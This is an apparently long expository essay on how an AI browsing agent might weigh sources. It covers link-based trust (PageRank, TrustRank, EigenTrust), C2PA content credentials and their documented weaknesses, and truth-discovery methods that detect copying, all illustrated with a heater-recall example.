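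In the four-page web, with the regulator as the only seed, the scores change as follows.

| | PageRank | Regulator as seed | Same, after the newspaper links to the blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 40.7% | 49.2% | 43.4% |
| Manufacturer | 31.3% | 29.8% | 25.4% |
| Newspaper | 24.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |
| Blog | 3.8% | 0% | 6.9% |

The blog's share drops to zero, although there may be nothing wrong with the blog. One link from the newspaper then gives it a larger share than it had under PageRank.

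The method depends on good sites seldom linking to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues assume that this holds because people who make useful pages have little reason to send readers to spam. But they note that spammers can get links from good sites by posting them on a respectable site's message board, or by setting up a "honey pot", such as a copy of useful software manuals with hidden links to spam, and waiting for people to link to it. The method limits the damage by weakening trust at every step and splitting it among a page's links. If some trust reaches a spammer, a link farm can amplify it by passing the surfer back and forth, but only by a factor of about 3.6, however many pages the farm has.

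Choosing the seeds took a lot of judgement. Trust flows out of the seeds, so Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for sites from which a surfer could reach many others, and listed the top 25,000. Many were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire public web directory. The researchers kept the roughly 7,900 sites that appeared in a major directory, checked the first 1,250 by hand, and accepted 178. A site qualified only if an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company, controlled it. TrustRank therefore starts from a list very like the one in the first view, but much shorter.

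With these 178 seeds, the top five groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites that PageRank had put in its second group fell by seven groups on average. The method was much less useful lower in the ranking. Of the sampled sites in the top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those ten groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so the method couldn't rank them against each other.

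"Good" here meant only that a site wasn't spam. The good sites in the sample included 13 that had no real content and existed to receive clicks from banner ads. A popular site that got every recall wrong would also have counted as good. Ideally, Gyöngyi and colleagues wanted a score of 0.7 to mean that 70 out of 100 pages with that score were good. They thought this very hard to achieve and mainly aimed to rank pages in the right order, so an agent can't use the score as the reliability *r* in Bayes' rule.

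A year earlier, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, had applied nearly the same equation to file sharing, where strangers download files from one another and some of the files are fakes. Each user, or peer, gives every other peer a score equal to its good downloads from that peer minus its bad ones, counting negative totals as zero. It then divides these scores by their sum. This gives each peer the same total amount of trust to hand out, so a cheat can't simply award a friend a million points. If *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the share that peer *i* gives to peer *j*, the overall trust in *j* is

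$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

The second term serves the same purpose as the seeds. With probability *a*, the surfer jumps to one of a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, so it can't get stuck in a group of peers who praise only each other. Peers with no good experiences to report also pass their trust to the pre-trusted peers. In simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the peers worked together to defeat it.

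These ratings are better evidence than links, because someone who has opened a file knows whether it was a fake. But EigenTrust also assumes that peers who supply honest files will give honest ratings. A similar assumption about websites is weaker, since a newspaper can be careful about its own stories without being careful about what it links to. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and add that none of them may belong to a gang, but they leave how to choose them to other researchers.

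### Why the seeds can't be left out

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule for scoring sites can resist every Sybil attack, in which one party creates false identities in order to look like many. Symmetric rules are a large class of formulas that need no seeds and look only at the pattern of links. As Traupman explains, relabelling the sites under such a rule leaves the scores unchanged. PageRank is symmetric, while TrustRank and EigenTrust aren't, because their scores depend on which sites are the seeds. According to Loiseau's slides, the result holds even if the attacker can create only one false identity.

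An attacker who can create as many pages as they like could copy the entire web, page for page and link for link, onto their own servers. The copy would include a regulator, a newspaper and blogs. A rule that scores sites only by the pattern of links would give the forged regulator exactly the same score as the real one, because the two patterns are identical.

*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) uses two copies of the web to prove a broader result. Any ranking that ignores which sites are trusted must give at least half of the total score to one of the copies, and that copy could be the spammer's. The spammer would then have at least half of all the trust without having taken over any real site. Nobody is going to copy the whole web, but a link farm is a cheap way to do the same thing on a smaller scale.

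The regress returns in the choice of seeds. Links alone can't settle whether trust should start at a regulator's real site or at a forged copy, so someone has to decide. But a few seeds can support judgements about millions of sites, and different people can use different seeds. A shopper who distrusts the government, for example, could start from a consumer magazine.

Having a starting point isn't always enough to prevent manipulation. One alternative to TrustRank treats links as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the starting point to each page. According to Loiseau, a site can't raise its own score under this rule by creating false identities, but it can still rise in rank, so it must be lowering the scores of others. PathRank, which depends on the shortest chain of links from the starting point, prevents gains in both score and rank. The fake pages can only be reached through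 the attacker's own page, so they can't provide a shorter route to it.

Seeds also distort the ranking. If the surfer always jumps back to one site, that site gets at least 15% of the total score, however unimportant it is, and its neighbours score too high. Farach-Colton and colleagues propose computing the scores separately from several trusted sites and keeping each page's lowest score, so a page ranks high only if it scores well from all of them. With *k* trusted sites, their guarantee against spam is weaker by a factor of at most about 3*k*. They also describe an extreme rule, SuperTrust, which gives a score only to the trusted sites. Spam has no effect on it, but it leaves the rest of the web unranked, as a strict allow-list does. Link-based trust is less secure than SuperTrust but covers more pages.

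Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can have all three properties they want, so they aim for one that tolerates Sybil attacks. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, describes a protocol that lets honest users deal with each other reliably while limiting the damage each malicious user can do. But it is designed for people who deal with one another repeatedly, and an agent that reads six pages about a heater to answer a shopper usually doesn't learn the outcome.

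### Links in AI search

A web-browsing agent rarely sees how sites link to one another. The search company may have analysed the links, but it combines that analysis with other factors when it ranks results, and it normally keeps its method secret. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) lists secrecy among the few things that protect many existing reputation systems from manipulation. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking where the trust starts.

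In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (December 2025) compared what the two kinds of search show people. They sent 55,936 queries, mostly trending topics and related questions, to Google, Bing and six AI products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search. On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages, while a page of ordinary results had 10.3. Of all the sites found, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in the AI answers.

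That 37% may overstate how different the two kinds of search are. Zhang and colleagues collected only the first page of ordinary results, so a site counted as missing from Google may have been on the second. They also pooled six AI products against two search engines, which gave the AI products more chances to turn up something unusual. But the overlap averaged below 40% even when they compared one AI product with one search engine, query by query. AI products rewrite the user's query before searching, which probably explains part of the difference.

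When an AI product and a search engine returned the same site, it was first in the search results more often than in any other position. The first position accounted for 23% of these matches on Bing and 15% on Google. With about ten results on a page, the figure would be roughly 10% if position made no difference, so the preference for Google's top result was modest.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the AI products favour less popular sites. This is true compared with Google, but not always compared with Bing. Google's median site was the 746th most visited in the world, while the median was 713th for ChatGPT, 1,362nd for Perplexity, 1,809th for AI Mode and 2,412th for Bing. Only Grok, Gemini and Copilot had less popular median sites than Bing. In news, ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more than the search engines did. Both are OpenAI publishing partners, so commercial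 deals may explain this better than links do.

The AI products were no more reliable overall than the search engines, according to Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. These ratings cover only news and media sites, and the averages are hard to interpret. Bing scored best largely because bing.com and cambridge.org made up 28% and 9% of the rated sites it returned. Gemini scored worst, but 41% of its rated citations were to Wikipedia, which Media Bias/Fact Check puts slightly below the midpoint of its scale, so the low score is weak evidence against Gemini if Wikipedia is fairly accurate. Security companies flagged as malicious between 0.23% and 0.34% of the sites from the AI products, compared with 0.23% of those from Google and 0.42% of those from Bing.

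Zhang and colleagues didn't count incoming links, so their results can't show how much of PageRank's influence survives in AI search. They did find that the sites appearing only in AI answers tended to have more outgoing links. This may only be because well-referenced pages are useful. But if AI products reward the links themselves, that would be a mistake, because anyone can add links to good sites for free. Farach-Colton and colleagues describe how HITS, an early rival of PageRank that gave credit for linking to good pages, had become unusable by 2007 because of spam. Zhang and colleagues used models from mid-2025, such as GPT-5 Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages have probably changed since.

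### The heater again

Without any list, link analysis would correctly rank the regulator's site far above the others in the heater case, because retailers, newspapers and other public bodies link to it. The newspaper would probably come second and the blogs last. But this ranks whole sites, and the shopper is asking about one claim. The regulator gained its links over many years, and they don't show whether its recall page is up to date this week. The newspaper's story is new, and the only links to it may be from the four blogs.

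Those four links would raise the story's PageRank, but they shouldn't make the agent much more confident, since a blogger who copies a story and links to it hasn't checked anything. The links are more useful for tracing where the story came from. If all four blogs link to the newspaper as their source, the agent probably has one report of a recall, not five.

Suppose somebody with a grudge wrote the blog posts and the newspaper took the story from them. If trust starts at the regulator, no number of farm pages could have made those blogs trusted by themselves. But conscientious newspapers link to their sources, so this one would pass some of its trust to the blog that fooled it, as in the last column of the table above. The formula would pass on just as much trust through a link to a blog that the newspaper was debunking, but an agent that reads the sentence around the link can usually tell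 the difference.

The agent should therefore open the newspaper's story and follow its links. If they lead to a notice on the manufacturer's own site, the recall is almost certainly real. If they lead to one of the blogs, the story adds little evidence beyond the blog's own post.

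## Trust by signed record of origin

An agent can follow links back to an original only if whoever copied the story linked to it. The third view is that content should carry a signed record of its history, or provenance, as proof of origin, and that an agent should check this record before anything else.

There is good reason to start with origin, because an agent can't apply a newspaper's reliability to a story until it knows that the newspaper published it. Origin is also easier to check than reliability. A program can calculate whether the holder of a certain key signed a file, and two programs working correctly should get the same answer. A website's certificate already establishes a page's origin for an agent connected to the site. But it doesn't help with a copy on a blog or in a search company's store of saved pages, and the agent can't use it later to prove to anyone else where the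 page came from. A signature inside the file can be copied along with it and checked wherever the copy is found.

The leading standard for such records is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version, 2.4, covers images, video, audio, PDFs and common office files.

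### Inside a credential

Suppose a photographer for the local newspaper takes a picture of a scorched heater with a camera that supports the standard. Following C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera first writes a set of assertions, or statements about the photo, which might include the camera model and a thumbnail. One assertion contains a hash of the image. Because the hash would change if the file did, it ties the record to that exact file.

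The camera then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file.

A program called a validator works through this in reverse. It checks the signature on the claim, then compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and then compares the photo with the hash in the assertion. If someone has repainted the heater in the photo, the last comparison fails. If the forger also replaces the hash in the assertion, the assertion will no longer match its hash in the claim, and changing the claim to fix that will invalidate the signature. The forger could sign the new claim with a different key, so the validator also has to find out whose key it is.

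C2PA credentials are signed using X.509 certificates, the same format that websites use (C2PA, 2025). A validator reports a credential as "trusted" if the signer's certificate traces back to a certificate authority on the C2PA Trust List and everything else matches. If the record is intact but the certificate doesn't trace back to an authority on the list, the validator reports the credential only as "valid". Anyone can generate a key and sign a file, so a "valid" credential from an unknown signer is weak evidence of where the file came from.

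People will want to check photos after the signing certificates have expired. The signer can therefore get a timestamp from a time-stamping authority, a service that signs a statement that the signature existed at a given time. Years later, a validator can use the timestamp to confirm that the photo was signed while the certificate was still valid. Time-stamping authorities have their own trust list.

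### A photograph on its way to an agent

The newspaper's picture editor crops the photo to remove a lamp. If the editing software supports the standard, it validates the camera's manifest and writes a new one. The new manifest records the crop, includes the old manifest, and lists the original photo as an ingredient, which is C2PA's term for any file used to make another. It also contains a hash of the cropped picture and a new signature.

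An agent that receives this file can check that nobody has changed it since the crop. It can't repeat the check on the original, because the file no longer contains the pixels the editor removed, so it has to rely on the editing software's record that the original passed. But if the camera saved a thumbnail in its manifest, the agent may still be able to see the lamp.

If the cropping software doesn't support the standard, the old hash won't match the cropped picture. The newspaper can then bring the picture back into software that does support it, and according to C2PA, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

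Next, the newspaper's website makes a smaller copy for phones, and a blogger takes a screenshot of that copy. Either step can remove the manifest. C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest online and link the picture to it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a value computed from the picture's appearance, and it should stay similar when somebody resizes the picture. But attackers can sometimes remove or fake watermarks, and fingerprints only give probable matches.

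| What reaches the agent | What it can verify | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's original | The signer, and that the file hasn't changed since signing | That the camera recorded a real scene |
| A crop made in supporting software | The new signer, and that the crop hasn't changed since | That the original passed its checks |
| A crop made in other software | That the picture doesn't match its record | Who cropped it, and what else they changed |
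| A screenshot | Nothing, unless a watermark or fingerprint leads to a stored manifest | Everything in the blogger's caption |

The software that downloads the picture has to check its manifest, because a model that receives only the page's text or the picture's pixels doesn't get the manifest.

### Signed text

Agents mostly read text, for which support is much newer. C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3, in December 2025. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in C2PA 2.4. A publisher can append the manifest to a passage as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting. It can put a reference to the manifest in a comment, such as one in source code. For a web page, it can put the manifest or a link to it in the part of the HTML that visitors don't see.

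Early tools are incomplete. *Crate c2pa_html*, a software library for signing web pages, can test whether a page matches its hash but doesn't check signatures or whether to trust the signer. Hashes are also awkward to use on web pages. If a site shows each visitor different adverts, each version of the page needs its own hash, and if an agent converts the page to plain text before checking it, the hash won't match.

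*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a document format for agents that would extend C2PA to the origins of claims. Each document would include signed references to the documents it came from, so an agent could trace a claim back to its primary source. For the heater, these references would be more useful than a signed photo because, like links, they could show that the four blogs had copied the newspaper. But a signature can only show that a blogger declared a source, and a blogger who wanted to look like an independent witness could leave the newspaper out.

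### Do the records survive, and do agents read them?

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested whether social platforms preserve signed records of origin. In October 2025, its reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, though the test used only one clip. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see it.

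Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran larger tests of whether platforms label AI content. A platform can pass such a test without preserving the record, because it can read a credential, add a label and then delete the credential. In October 2025, five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Some failures began before the upload. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own generator. Other failures occurred because platforms read only some of the records. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Pinterest recognised C2PA metadata from OpenAI but not from Google.

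These audits show that a company's membership of the coalition is a poor guide to whether it preserves or uses the records. They used AI-generated content on social media, so they don't measure how often a newspaper's website keeps the credentials from its photographers' cameras.

Some AI products can now read credentials. In May 2026, 9to5Google reported, Google began letting people ask Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search whether AI had made an image, and the answers draw on C2PA metadata. IT Brief New Zealand reported that similar checks were coming to Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI has a public checker, and in July it announced a version that developers can build into their own software. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows that the reply includes the credential's status and the issuer's name, which an agent could use. But OpenAI designed the checker to find signals from its own products, so it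 wouldn't help with a newspaper's photo.

Each of these checks starts when a person or developer requests it. No company appears to have announced a browsing agent that automatically checks credentials on the pages it opens.

### The flying pug and other failures

In late August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photos. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw involving the camera's ability to merge several exposures into one photo. The Z6III would sign the merged photo even if one of the exposures came from a camera without Content Credentials.

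Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, then generated an AI picture of a pug flying a plane, converted it to Nikon's raw image format and used the multiple-exposure mode to get it signed. Nikon had suspended the service by then, but according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

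Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but this did not solve the problem. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that months after the revocation, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature on a forged image as valid. A second tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy. It also forbids the use of published lists of revoked certificates, though Golaszewski and colleagues think these lists would protect privacy better than the method it allows.

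Their study covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found other faults. The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace one timestamp with another without detection. A signer can also leave parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the location data, and the researchers gave a photo a false location without a validator detecting the change. They also examined an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. In an example in the specification, a camera's manifest "would remain valid indefinitely".

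None of this involved breaking the cryptography, and most of the faults look fixable. Google and C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The disagreement between validators may be the biggest problem for an agent, because the appeal of starting with origin was that honest programs would reach the same answer about it.

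### Who spoke, and whether it is true

Even a perfect signature would show only who signed something, and the signer might be lying or mistaken. C2PA concedes this, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signature can't reveal events that nobody recorded. A genuine photo of a scorched heater may show a different model, or one that someone set on fire. The photo's credential doesn't cover the caption unless the publisher signs both together.

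Defenders reply that a stable identity lets a source build a track record. If the newspaper signs its stories with the same identity for ten years, an agent can collect them, check how many were right, and use that record to judge the next one. Signing also stops forgers from using the newspaper's identity and makes it hard for the newspaper to disown its mistakes. I think defenders are right about what signatures could do, but the default signature often names the wrong party. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the core C2PA signature comes from the hardware or software vendor. A thousand accurate photos signed this way would build a track record for Nikon or Adobe, but hardly any for the photographer.

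The working group's specification lets a named person or organisation add their own signed statement. But C2PA leaves other specifications to define how that statement expresses identity, so an agent needs another reason to believe the name. Some honest sources also can't use a stable public identity, such as C2PA's example of a human rights defender who films police violence and needs to stay anonymous. A dishonest source can abandon a bad record by signing under a new name, so an agent shouldn't put much trust in a new name. On the open web, a newspaper's domain name already provides a stable identity for stories on its site, and signatures mainly extend this to copies elsewhere.

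The objection is weaker for statements that are true because of who makes them. If a manufacturer announces a recall of its heater, there is a recall, whatever its engineers think about the fault. The same is true of a court's judgment or a company's refund policy. For such statements, proving the origin comes close to proving the claim, provided nobody has withdrawn it since.

### When there is no credential

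C2PA's advice on missing credentials is inconsistent. Its deployment guidance recommends treating content without them "cautiously", while its explainer answers "Maybe" to whether such content should be distrusted and warns against assuming anything from the absence alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says a manifest is evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent".

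Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an agent gives a news photo a 90% chance of being genuine, and suppose that no fakes have trusted camera credentials. If 2% of genuine photos still have theirs when they reach the agent, a missing credential lowers the 90% to 89.8%. If 95% of genuine photos had them, it would lower the 90% to 31%. (These figures are invented.)

Adoption by camera makers isn't enough, because what matters is the share of photos that reach the agent with credentials. If every camera signed every photo but only one credential in ten survived publication, a missing credential would still lower the agent's estimate only to 89%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) similarly argues that treating a missing label as suspicious would deter people from stripping labels from AI content only if provenance tools covered all content, AI-generated or not, and websites widely kept the records.

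A single publisher can make a missing signature informative well before others adopt the standard. If a regulator announced that it signs every recall notice, an unsigned notice in its name would be suspicious, at least if the agent found it somewhere that doesn't strip signatures.

### Who vouches for the signers?

The trust list brings the regress back. The agent trusts the photo's record because a listed certificate authority issued the signer's certificate, and it trusts the authority because C2PA put it on the list. Some of these authorities also came up under the first view. DigiCert (2025), for example, was one of the first on the C2PA list and also issues certificates for websites.

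C2PA admits products through a conformance programme, which it launched in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. C2PA describes a pass as an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine the product's functions or source code. Trust over IP, whose governance model C2PA adopted, also said before the launch that the programme would initially focus on self-assertion.

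Certifying a camera is harder than certifying a website because no simple test can establish that a camera will never sign a fake. Nikon discovered this within about a week. Anyone who relies on the list therefore relies on C2PA's judgement about security. Google, Meta and Microsoft help to steer C2PA, and the programme may assess their products.

The answer also depends on which list a validator uses. C2PA froze an interim list on 1 January 2026 and is replacing it with the official one. Content signed under the interim list will still count as valid, but only under what C2PA calls the "legacy trust model". An agent's developer could add a list with the keys of regulators and newspapers, but would have to decide who belongs on it.

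### A signed recall notice

In the shopper's case, the agent reads the regulator's page and the newspaper's story on their own sites, whose certificates already establish where both came from. Signing the page and the story would therefore not change the earlier estimate of a 58% chance of a recall. A signed photo of the scorched heater wouldn't change it much either. Even a signed photo of a recall letter from the manufacturer would show only that a camera had photographed a letter.

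A recall notice signed by the manufacturer would be far stronger evidence, even if the agent found it on one of the blogs. Suppose blogs carry a copy of a genuine notice for half of all recalled heaters, and a forged one for 1 in 100 sound heaters. An unsigned copy raises the probability of a recall from 10% to 85%. If manufacturers sign all their notices and forgers can get a signature for only 1 in 10,000 sound heaters, a signed copy raises it to 99.8%. The agent would need a reliable way to tell that the signing key belonged to the manufacturer, which the default C2PA signature doesn't provide.

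Signing could also help with the regulator's slow updates. If the regulator signed its full recall list every day, an agent with a stored copy could tell how old the copy was and report, for example, that there was no recall as of Monday. The regulator should put the date in the signed list itself, since attackers can replace C2PA's separate timestamps.

Today the agent will probably find no credentials on any of the six pages, and it shouldn't count this against them. It can still check a recall notice on a blog against the manufacturer's own site.

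## Trust by track record and agreement

Signatures help an agent collect a source's past statements, but the agent still has to find out how many were right. On the fourth view, it can work this out from the reports themselves, without appointed authorities, links or signatures. Sources that usually agree with other independent sources are probably accurate, and claims made by accurate sources are probably true, so an agent with enough reports can estimate the accuracy of the sources and the truth of their claims together.

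A newspaper's past recall stories bear directly on its reliability *r*, which is what the agent wants to know, while its reputation, incoming links and certificate are at best stand-ins. The agent can also score a blog that nobody has ever rated, and it can lower the score of a good newspaper.

### Adding up six reports

Bayes' rule extends easily from one report to several if the sources err independently, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If there is a recall, the chance of seeing a given set of reports is *r* for each source that reports it, times 1 − *r* for each source that denies it. If there is no recall, the two swap places. Dividing the first product by the second gives

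$$\text{odds of a recall} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{\text{for}} \frac{r_i}{1-r_i} \div \prod_{\text{against}} \frac{r_j}{1-r_j}$$

Suppose the shopper's agent starts out thinking that a recall is as likely as not. It gives the regulator a reliability of 0.95, and the newspaper and the four blogs 0.7 each. The regulator's page divides the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each of the other five pages multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If all six are independent, the odds are

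$$\frac{2.33^5}{19} \approx 3.6$$

which is a probability of 78%. If the four blogs copied the newspaper, they add nothing, and the odds are 2.33/19, or about 0.12. The probability is then 11%. The agent could be looking at exactly the same six pages in both cases, so the answer depends on whether the blogs are independent. (The earlier estimate of 58% used separate rates for missed and invented recalls. One number per source keeps the arithmetic simple here.)

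Taking logarithms turns the rule into a weighted vote, with each source weighted by log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The regulator's vote counts for about three and a half times as much as a blog's. For sources like these, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that log-odds weights are the best possible if the agent knows the true reliabilities.

### Reports with a shared origin

Copying is often partial. A blogger who read the newspaper's story may also have phoned the manufacturer, and then the post is worth something, though less than an independent report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this. If the errors follow a normal distribution and every pair of reports has a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* reports are worth

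$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth 1.7, and even a million are worth less than two.

For yes-or-no questions, Shao and colleagues calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide when each report is right 65% of the time. The three reports count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if they are copies.

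The common advice to count each source once throws away evidence unless the reports are pure copies. Shao and colleagues gave several models this advice and also told them how the reports arose. When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the advice, but following it typically put their answers about 21 percentage points away from the correct probability. The advice did help Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were pure copies.

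*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that several imperfect summaries of one document add information, but with diminishing returns. Reading all four blogs might help an agent reconstruct what the newspaper printed, but it can't make the agent surer of a recall than the newspaper's own story would.

An agent can count independent reports by tracing each one back to whoever made the original observation. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this origin the "evidence root". Two sites that reprint one press release share a root, but two separate sets of interviews or measurements do not. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of ProMISe, a trial of a treatment for septic shock that produced two reports with the same registration number. A doctor who has read one of them learns much less from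 the other than from ARISE, a separate trial of the same treatment.

### Scoring sources without an answer key

The agent still needs a value of *r* for each source. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate one when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was the mistakes people make when recording a patient's condition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the method's two steps for modern use. The first uses the current estimates of everyone's error rates to calculate how probable each answer is. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene's model has a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it could represent a newspaper that misses many recalls but rarely invents one.

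A simpler version uses one number per source. Suppose the agent looks up eight older heaters. The regulator, the newspaper and one of the blogs agree about five, the blog alone disagrees about two, and the newspaper alone disagrees about one. The prior odds are even, and every source starts at 80%, so each multiplies or divides the odds by 4.

Where all three agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is 98.5%. Where two outvote one, the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 4 to 1, which is 80%. A source's new score is the average probability that its eight answers are right. Nobody outvoted the regulator, so it gets

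$$\frac{5 \times 98.5\% + 3 \times 80\%}{8} = 91.5\%$$

The blog lost two votes, and those two answers have only a 20% chance of being right. Its score falls to 76.5%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 80% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Newspaper | 80% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Blog | 80% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 74.3% | 75% |

The ranking looks sensible, but eight heaters are far too few to justify a score of 100%. A source with that score could never lose a later vote, no matter how many other sources disagreed with it.

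Learned weights of this kind help when sources differ in quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six judges whose errors were independent, and the learned weights beat an equal vote whenever some judges were better than others.

TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) applies the same loop to websites. For each claim, it calculates the chance that at least one of the sites making it is right, and ignores sites that make a different claim. On the shopper's six pages, that formula alone would put the chance of a recall at 99.8% and the chance of no recall at 95%. TruthFinder includes a correction for this overconfidence, but Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava found in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that a version of it still rated online bookshops' author lists as 91% accurate on average, when the true figure was 54%.

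In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) tried the idea on 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, that software had extracted from web pages. The software introduced far more errors than the pages contained. If it misread a page about Obama and recorded "Kenya", a simple loop would count the error against the page. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the software and the pages separately.

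Researchers estimated accuracy scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites, then checked 100 sites that scored above 0.9. They judged 85 to be trustworthy, of which only 20 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as with a site about Hindi films whose facts are mostly that the films are in Hindi. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that link-based scores and accuracy scores measure different things. It doesn't show how many accurate sites got low scores, because the researchers sampled only high-scoring ones.

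### Catching copiers by their mistakes

Copying can make the loop score the first blog above the regulator and the newspaper, even though it is the least accurate of the three. Suppose two more blogs had copied its answers about all eight heaters. The three blogs would then outvote the regulator and the newspaper on the two heaters where the first blog disagreed with both. After one round, the blogs would score 95% and the regulator 80%. Eventually the blogs would reach 100% and the regulator would drop to 75%.

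Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two accurate, independent sources will agree on many true answers but will rarely give the same false answer, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. With the settings they used for the bookshops, each correct author list that two shops share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each incorrect list they share multiplies the odds by about 400, and each book on which they differ multiplies the odds by 0.2.

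For a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the same formula gives about 4 instead of 400. An agent checking whether four blogs copied a newspaper should therefore look at the details. If all five pages have the same misprint in the heater's model number, the blogs almost certainly didn't find the recall independently.

The agent needs to know which answers are false before it can spot shared mistakes, so this is another loop. In an example from the same paper, five databases list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first database is right about all of them, and the fourth and fifth copied from the third. A simple majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. In the first round, the method calculates an 87% probability of copying between the first two databases as well, because they share three answers. Once it has provisional answers, all three turn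 out to be true, and the probability falls to 18%. It stays high for the three databases that really are connected. When the method also weights sources by accuracy, it gets all five employers right by the fourth round.

To tell which of two sources copied the other, *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) compares the answers the two share with the rest of what each one publishes. If a blog is right about everything it shares with a newspaper and wrong about everything else, the blog is probably the copier.

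The bookshop test had 877 shops and 24,364 listings. The researchers checked the chosen author lists for 100 books against the covers.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| One vote per shop | 71 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 79 |
| Votes discounted for copying | 83 |
| Both | 87 |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89 |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. In some of the researchers' simulations, weighting by accuracy without looking for copies was worse than a simple vote, for the same reason that the three blogs won above. Shops also often copied bad data from other shops. A vote among the ten most-copied shops was right for only 58% of the books.

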